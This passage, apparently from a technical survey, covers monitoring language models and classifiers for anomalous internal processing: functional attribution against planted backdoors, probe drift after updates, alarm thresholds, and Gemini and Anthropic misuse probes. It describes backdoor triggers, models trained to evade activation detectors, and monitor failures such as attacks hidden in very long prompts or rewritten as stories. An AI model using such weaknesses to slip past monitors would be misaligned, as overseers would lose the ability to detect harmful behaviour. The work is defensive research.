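If the centroids are one unit apart and the total variance is 100, the separation is 0.01. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. On the tasks other than arithmetic, the two characters were closer together in Llama than in Mistral, although the researchers had trained both models in the same way.

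A separate search suggests another reason why the attribution scores fell short. EleutherAI compared prompts that differed only in the name, and looked for the connections that switched the model from one behaviour to the other. On several tasks, a connection between the MLPs in layers 30 and 31 seemed to play a large part, but scores based on attention heads could not reveal it. Finding it also required known examples of Bob's behaviour, which a monitor does not have.

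EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop a behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it, and then gave the work a lower priority.

### Scoring a whole batch

The detectors described so far compare each new input only with the trusted set. EleutherAI had more success with detectors that also used the rest of the test set, without labels showing which cases were Bob's. The best one first rescales the activations so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the test data then have a variance of 5 in some direction, something new is probably happening there. The detector gives extra weight to distance along such directions.

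On Mistral, this raised the average AUROC to 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the best detector that judged inputs one at a time. On Llama, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76.

The gain arose because the test set contained many examples of Bob using one consistent rule, which together stretched the data in the same direction. EleutherAI points out that the advantage could disappear if a model had more kinds of unusual behaviour than the operator had examples. A batch detector also cannot stop the first harmful output, because it must collect a batch before it can score anything.

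### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani avoid activations altogether in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, which they published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They ask whether a new output depends on the same weights as the model's outputs on trusted inputs, which is the parameter rule for deciding when two computations count as the same mechanism. The procedure has three steps:

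1. Change the model's weights slightly at random, many times over. A pull towards the original weights keeps the changes small, and the sampling favours weights that still do well on a separate set of trusted inputs.
2. After each change, record the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. The right answer to the new input is unknown, so the loss measures how well the altered model still predicts the original model's answer.
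3. Check whether the losses rise and fall together. If the loss on the new input does not move with the losses on the trusted inputs, flag it.

Write ℓ(x; w) for the loss on input x when the weights are w. In its basic form, the score is the average covariance with the trusted inputs z:

score(x) = mean over z of Cov_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)]

A low score indicates an anomaly. The following invented case has one trusted image, an ordinary new image and a new image containing a backdoor trigger:

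| Change to the weights | Loss, trusted image | Loss, ordinary new image | Loss, triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The covariance is the average of four products, each of which is a trusted loss's deviation from its average times the other image's corresponding deviation. This gives (0 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0) / 4 = 0.03 for the ordinary image and (0.06 + 0 + 0 + 0.06) / 4 = 0.03 for the triggered image.

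The covariance misses the difference because the triggered image's loss varies so much. Keenan and colleagues found that this often happens with anomalous inputs, so they normally use the correlation, which divides the covariance by the two standard deviations. The correlation is 0.95 for the ordinary image and 0.32 for the triggered one. For classifiers, they can also average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, since a normal photograph of a ship only has to resemble the trusted photographs of ships.

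### Sharp and flat directions

A network's loss on trusted inputs rises quickly when its weights move in "sharp" directions and barely changes when they move in "flat" ones. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to rely mainly on flat directions, because otherwise it would damage the model's normal performance and ordinary testing would expose it.

For small changes, the covariance is approximately

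Cov ≈ g(z)ᵀ Σ g(x), where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

Here g is the gradient of an input's loss with respect to the weights, and H describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction. β sets how strongly the sampling penalizes increases in the trusted loss, and γ sets how strongly it pulls the weights toward their starting values.

Suppose a network has two weights, one sharp with a curvature of 9 and one flat with a curvature of 0. If β and γ are both 1, the diagonal entries of Σ are 0.1 and 1. If a trusted input has gradient (2, 0) and an ordinary new input has gradient (1, 0), their covariance is 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 and their correlation is 1. A triggered input with gradient (0, 3) has a covariance of 0 with the trusted input. In practice the separation is less clean, but even a triggered input with gradient (1, 3) has a correlation of only about 0.10 with the trusted input.

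The researchers tested this account on a network of about 12,500 weights that read handwritten digits. They ordered the directions from sharpest to flattest and counted how many it took to cover 90% of the squared length of the gradients, which was 208 for normal images and 1,605 for triggered ones. According to their theory, detection should succeed if a certain ratio exceeds 1, and they measured 1.15. They note that the derivation does not strictly apply to real neural networks and that larger models may behave differently.

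By the same argument, the method could also raise false alarms. A direction is flat if changing the weights along it doesn't affect the model's behaviour on trusted inputs. The weights behind a harmless skill that no trusted input requires would therefore look flat too, so the method could flag that skill along with a backdoor. Critics of ARC's proposal raised the same problem, that good behaviour can have a new cause.

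### Results on backdoors

On images, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of networks with planted backdoors. It reports a defence effectiveness rating, which is not an AUROC:

rating = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by four percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. The best version of functional attribution that evaluates one image at a time also averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, while the best of seven existing defences averaged 0.83. Simply averaging the correlations gave 0.89.

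These averages are for networks in which attackers had tampered with 5% of the training images. When attackers tampered with 0.1%, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59, not far above the rating for using no defence. For defences that score individual images, the researchers also chose the threshold that gave the best rating, which an operator could not do without known attacks.

The language model experiments used two kinds of planted trigger. One was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the other was a short biography of the user, which counted as a trigger if it described a software engineer. Either trigger was supposed to make the model reply with the same hostile phrase. The table compares the AUROC of functional attribution with that of the best of four activation-based detectors.

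| Model and trigger | Training examples | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

A model can also be trained so that activation-based detectors often miss its planted behaviour. On one such model, Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.660, while functional attribution scored 1.000.

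The test on language models was easier than it appears from these numbers. The researchers included a triggered case only if the model gave the hostile phrase, and a normal case only if it did not, so searching the replies for that phrase would have given a perfect AUROC. Functional attribution also measures the loss on the model's own reply, so its scores may depend partly on the unusual wording and not only on an unusual mechanism.

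An experiment on a quirky arithmetic model avoids this problem because both Alice and Bob answer "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated them perfectly. But it used the whole test set, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the prompts used the original two names. Activation detectors had also done very well on addition, even in EleutherAI's harder version of the test.

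### Other unusual inputs

The evidence is weaker for ordinary out-of-distribution images. For this test, Keenan and colleagues changed the loss to measure how far all of the model's class probabilities moved. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, the single-image version reached an AUROC of 0.865 for out-of-distribution images similar to the training data and 0.904 for very different ones, compared with 0.906 and 0.930 for the nearest-neighbour detector. The nearest-neighbour detector also did slightly better on networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. A version that compared all the test images with one another beat the nearest-neighbour detector on the very different images, but not on the similar ones.

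These results do not establish how well the method detects unusual processing, because the benchmark counts an unflagged image from another dataset as a miss even if the network processed it in its usual way.

Using the whole test set, functional attribution also detected images that an attacker had altered to cause a mistake, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98 for four attack methods. EleutherAI had found that Mahalanobis distance detected such images with an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, but no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist them.

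### Cost and the trusted set

Functional attribution has to run the model on every input after each change to the weights. On one high-end graphics processor, 2,000 changes took about 0.12 seconds per image. Using 250 changes would take about 0.015 seconds and lose little accuracy. With 1,000 changes, Gemma took 12 seconds per input and Llama took 26. Activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor first and running functional attribution only on the inputs it flags.

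The method needs few trusted examples. On one backdoored image network, 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 helped little. The trusted set doesn't have to be perfectly clean either. When 5% of it contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The version that averaged within classes did better with a clean set, but its AUROC fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger to the trusted set made almost no difference.

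### Planted and natural mechanisms

Keenan and colleagues chose backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively on their own. They hope a detector that works on planted mechanisms will also work on natural ones. It may not, because researchers can keep a backdoor's trigger out of the trusted set, whereas a model may use a natural shortcut throughout that set, as the tank detector used brightness. In that case, no input would stand out as anomalous.

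Planting a behaviour can also leave traces that ordinary training would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. The study compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference was enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent given this information was over 30 times better at identifying the details of the fine-tuning than agents that could only question the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but sometimes made the behaviour harder to instil.

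This trace appears even on unrelated text, so it should also be present in the trusted set and would not by itself separate Bob's prompts from Alice's. But a behaviour that training imprints so strongly may also be unusually easy to detect when active.

Poorly made test models can make a behaviour harder to find. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' ordinary conversation and made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from the original model's. Wang and colleagues repaired much of the damage by retraining the models to prefer one answer over another instead of copying target answers.

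Wang and colleagues then tested the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into the words they make most likely. It became more useful for finding the hidden rule in the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. In another 19 models, its success had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. They therefore recommend checking that a test model shows the planted behaviour, keeps its abilities and still writes naturally. They also suggest averaging its weights with those of the original model, which weakens the side effects but can also weaken the planted behaviour.

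Their experiments concern tools for discovering what a model has learned, and nobody has yet repeated them with detectors that flag individual inputs. Some evidence already suggests that how well those detectors work also depends on the kind of behaviour. Johnston and colleagues tried a probe modelled on one that had worked well on "sleeper agents", models with a planted harmful behaviour. It averaged only 0.642 on Mistral's quirky tasks. They warn that detection could fall to chance on real tasks, and that finding out whether it will work requires a benchmark much closer to the intended use.

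## Running such a monitor: reference data, thresholds and alarms

An alarm from any of these monitors means that the model handled an input differently from the inputs in the reference set, so what staff can conclude from the alarm depends on which inputs are in that set.

If the reference set is the training data, an alarm means that the model did nothing similar in training. The absence of an alarm does not mean that the answer is right, because models get some of their own training examples wrong. One classifier in Joris Guérin and colleagues' *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. They fitted a monitor that draws the smallest box around each class's activations and flags anything outside it. A single misclassified image can stretch this box a long way. For example, if the correctly classified images have activations between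 2 and 4 on some neuron and a misclassified one has 9, the monitor will accept a new image with an activation of 7 there. Leaving the misclassified images out of the reference set raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct.

An operator can instead use logged requests from a period when the model performed well. An alarm then means something differs from that period. The logs contain the real mix of requests, but also any failures that nobody noticed. If the model fails on one request in 10,000, a million logged requests include about 100 failures, and the monitor may treat whatever the model did in those cases as normal.

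Staff can avoid most of this by checking every answer in a smaller trusted set by hand, so that an alarm means the model's processing resembles none of the checked cases. But a smaller set can leave out harmless kinds of request. If one kind makes up one in a thousand requests, a random set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no example of it, and the monitor may then raise an alarm whenever one arrives. Hand-checking can also miss problems, and even a few triggered images in the trusted set made functional attribution less accurate.

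### When the model changes

Updating a model can change its activations, which makes the old baseline wrong. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this affects probes that detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and prompts that a model should refuse. Duan trained the probes on two open language models, froze the probes, and retested them after 12 kinds of model update.

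Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model was also quantized. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70, and probes for personal information degraded the most.

Probes retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still present. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 stale probes in the test, although a repair only had to recover half the lost AUROC or bring AUROC back above 0.70 to count as successful.

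Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples, called anchors, instead of by the model's own coordinates. An update that rotates all the activations together may change every number in them, but it doesn't change the angles. Probes that use these angles held up better after updates than standard ones, and even worked on other models. On average they kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on its own model would typically keep at least 0.84. AUROC barely fell for predicting the right answer to multiple-choice questions from MMLU (0.962 to 0.959), but it fell from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

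After a model is updated, the simplest way to correct a monitor of unfamiliar processing is to run the reference set through the updated model and compute a new baseline. Staff should recheck the model's answers on the reference set before computing the baseline. Otherwise, any fault the update introduced on those inputs will be treated as normal.

### Rare failures and the cost of errors

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 lead to failures. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 requests, which is 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%. AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on how rare failures are.

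Whether 9,999 false alarms are too many depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the share of requests that fail. The expected cost per request, in the form that Munigety used for the SAE monitors, is

cost = p × (1 − detection rate) × cost of a missed failure + (1 − p) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The operator computes this cost for every possible threshold and picks the cheapest. The table shows the calculation for the million requests, using invented detection rates and a cost of $1 per false alarm.

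| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Total if a miss costs $100 | Total if a miss costs $500 | Total if a miss costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | $100,090 | $100,490 | $119,990 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | $10,999 | $14,999 | $209,999 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | $5,000 | $21,000 | $801,000 |
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | $10,000 | $50,000 | $2,000,000 |

The best threshold is different for each cost of a miss. When a miss costs $100, the middle threshold is worse than having no monitor. The formula assumes that reviewing a true alarm always prevents the harm.

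Google DeepMind set its thresholds in a similar way for probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of two error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests and 5 for missed attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. But these weights apply to rates, and attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a single missed attack would count about 1,000 times as much as a single false alarm.

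### Errors or novelty

These calculations count failures, whereas most tests of the detectors in earlier sections count foreign inputs. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong outputs, so researchers should judge it by the errors it catches. Novelty is only a proxy for error and is hard to define. As they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. No brightness level obviously marks where the photographs become out of distribution, but for most of them it is clear whether the model's label is right.

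A simulated perfect detector of foreign images caught every error on images from new classes. It still missed more than 7% of all errors in at least half of those tests, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the foreign images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker. Real monitors also ranked differently at catching errors than at catching foreign images. The monitor that draws boxes around activations caught the most errors but did not stand out at catching foreign images.

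*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also holds that a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs came from. The same standard applies to monitors that detect unfamiliar processing. For the runway network, Valentin and colleagues note that errors of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. Its monitor should therefore catch those errors.

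Testing this way requires examples of failures for which the correct answers are known. An operator who tunes a monitor to the failures collected so far may miss new kinds, and catching those is the main reason to look for novelty. Guérin and colleagues suggest including foreign inputs in the tests but still scoring the monitor by how well it detects the model's errors.

### Predicting a robot's failures

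In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested a monitor directly against failures of OpenVLA, an open model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They ran the model on five simulated tasks, with 100 attempts in each condition. A black rectangle over part of the image cut the model's success rate from 57% to 17%.

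They recorded the activations in one layer at every step and trained a probe on them to recognise steps shortly before a failure. Within failed attempts with the rectangle, the probe separated the last 15 steps before the failure from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly reached 0.496, no better than chance.

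The probe did much worse on a shift it had not seen in training. When the researchers moved the camera image around instead of covering part of it, AUROC fell to 0.689. They could not compute AUROC for altered colours, because the robot succeeded in all 100 attempts. This is odd, since the robot failed 43 times with unaltered images, and a change of colour seems unlikely to explain the difference.

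Even the high score may be too optimistic, because the attempts used to test the probe had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as those used to train it. The score may partly reflect the probe's familiarity with those situations. Simple rules set the time of each failure, and nobody checked those times by hand.

The researchers then set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from attempts with unaltered images. The probe still gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt on this same data. Some may have been justified, since the robot often fails without any shift, but the arm would rarely finish if an operator stopped it at every warning. Mahato and Ren conclude that the activations contain information about coming failures, but they do not conclude that the probe could predict failures in new attempts.

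### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Unlike a monitor of unfamiliar processing, the Gemini probes learn from labelled examples of attacks. But they read the same activations, and their results show how a shift can break the monitor itself. Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in prompts padded with large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For comparison, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to judge each prompt.

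| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, using only its highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
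| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging fails because it dilutes the signal. If 50 tokens of an attack score 10 and all the others score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.0005 in a prompt of a million. Taking the highest score avoids this, but in a million harmless tokens there are many more chances for one to score high by accident. The ten-token average is a compromise, because a single stray token affects it less. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources. A detector that averages activations over a whole prompt before measuring their distance from a reference set could dilute the signal in the same way.

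Other shifts remained difficult. The ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 14% and 21% of these attacks, respectively.

### What each method costs to run

A probe or a distance between activations uses only numbers that the model has already computed, while other methods need far more computation. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes needed less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used by the language models they were compared with.

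| Method | Extra work for each request | Practical on every request? |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, activation distances and ranges | a small calculation on existing activations | yes |
| SAE features | running the encoder on each token | often |
| Attributions from gradients | a backward pass, roughly as costly as two forward passes | only if the operator can pay about three times as much |
| Counterfactual simulation | a forward pass for each base prompt | no, but possible for flagged requests |
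| Functional attribution | hundreds of forward passes | no, but possible for flagged requests |
| Circuit discovery, one connection at a time | a forward pass for each connection | no |

The encoder of the Llama SAE with 65,536 features does about 268 million multiplications per token (4,096 activations × 65,536 features), around 3% of the work Llama does for the same token. Circuit discovery takes far more compute, since Gemma 2 2B has more than 79,000 connections to test. The faster gradient estimates usually cover a whole batch, so they suit periodic checks better than decisions about single requests.

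Operators can combine cheap and expensive methods in a cascade, where the expensive method checks only the cases the cheap one leaves uncertain. In the Gemini study, the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. A cascade cannot catch a failure that the first stage scores as clearly safe. If a probe misses 99% of long attacks by giving them very low scores, those attacks never reach the second model.

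The monitor's speed also matters. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that runs probes on live language models in two ways. An inline probe can stop a request before the model produces the next token, but the model has to wait for the probe to finish. Other probes run alongside the model, and if one falls behind, the software drops some of its data instead of slowing the reply.

### Internal monitors in use

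Google has deployed misuse probes in Gemini, drawing on work by Kramár and colleagues. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with a small separate classifier. On conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combination could resist attacks better than the small classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computation. One reason is that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier tend to overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

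*Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, collects figures from AI companies' own reports. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. The company later estimated the overhead at about 1% of computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, its system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or 500 per million. OpenAI monitors all tool-using requests to Astra outside the company for signs of misalignment, and says that this takes significant computation.

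There is little independent evidence on monitoring generative AI in production. Naveed and colleagues found that what is known comes mainly from vendors and other sources outside academic journals. The probes that Google and Anthropic describe show that reading activations takes little enough compute to be practical on live traffic. But these probes are built to detect known kinds of misuse, so their use doesn't show whether an alarm for unfamiliar processing would be useful there.
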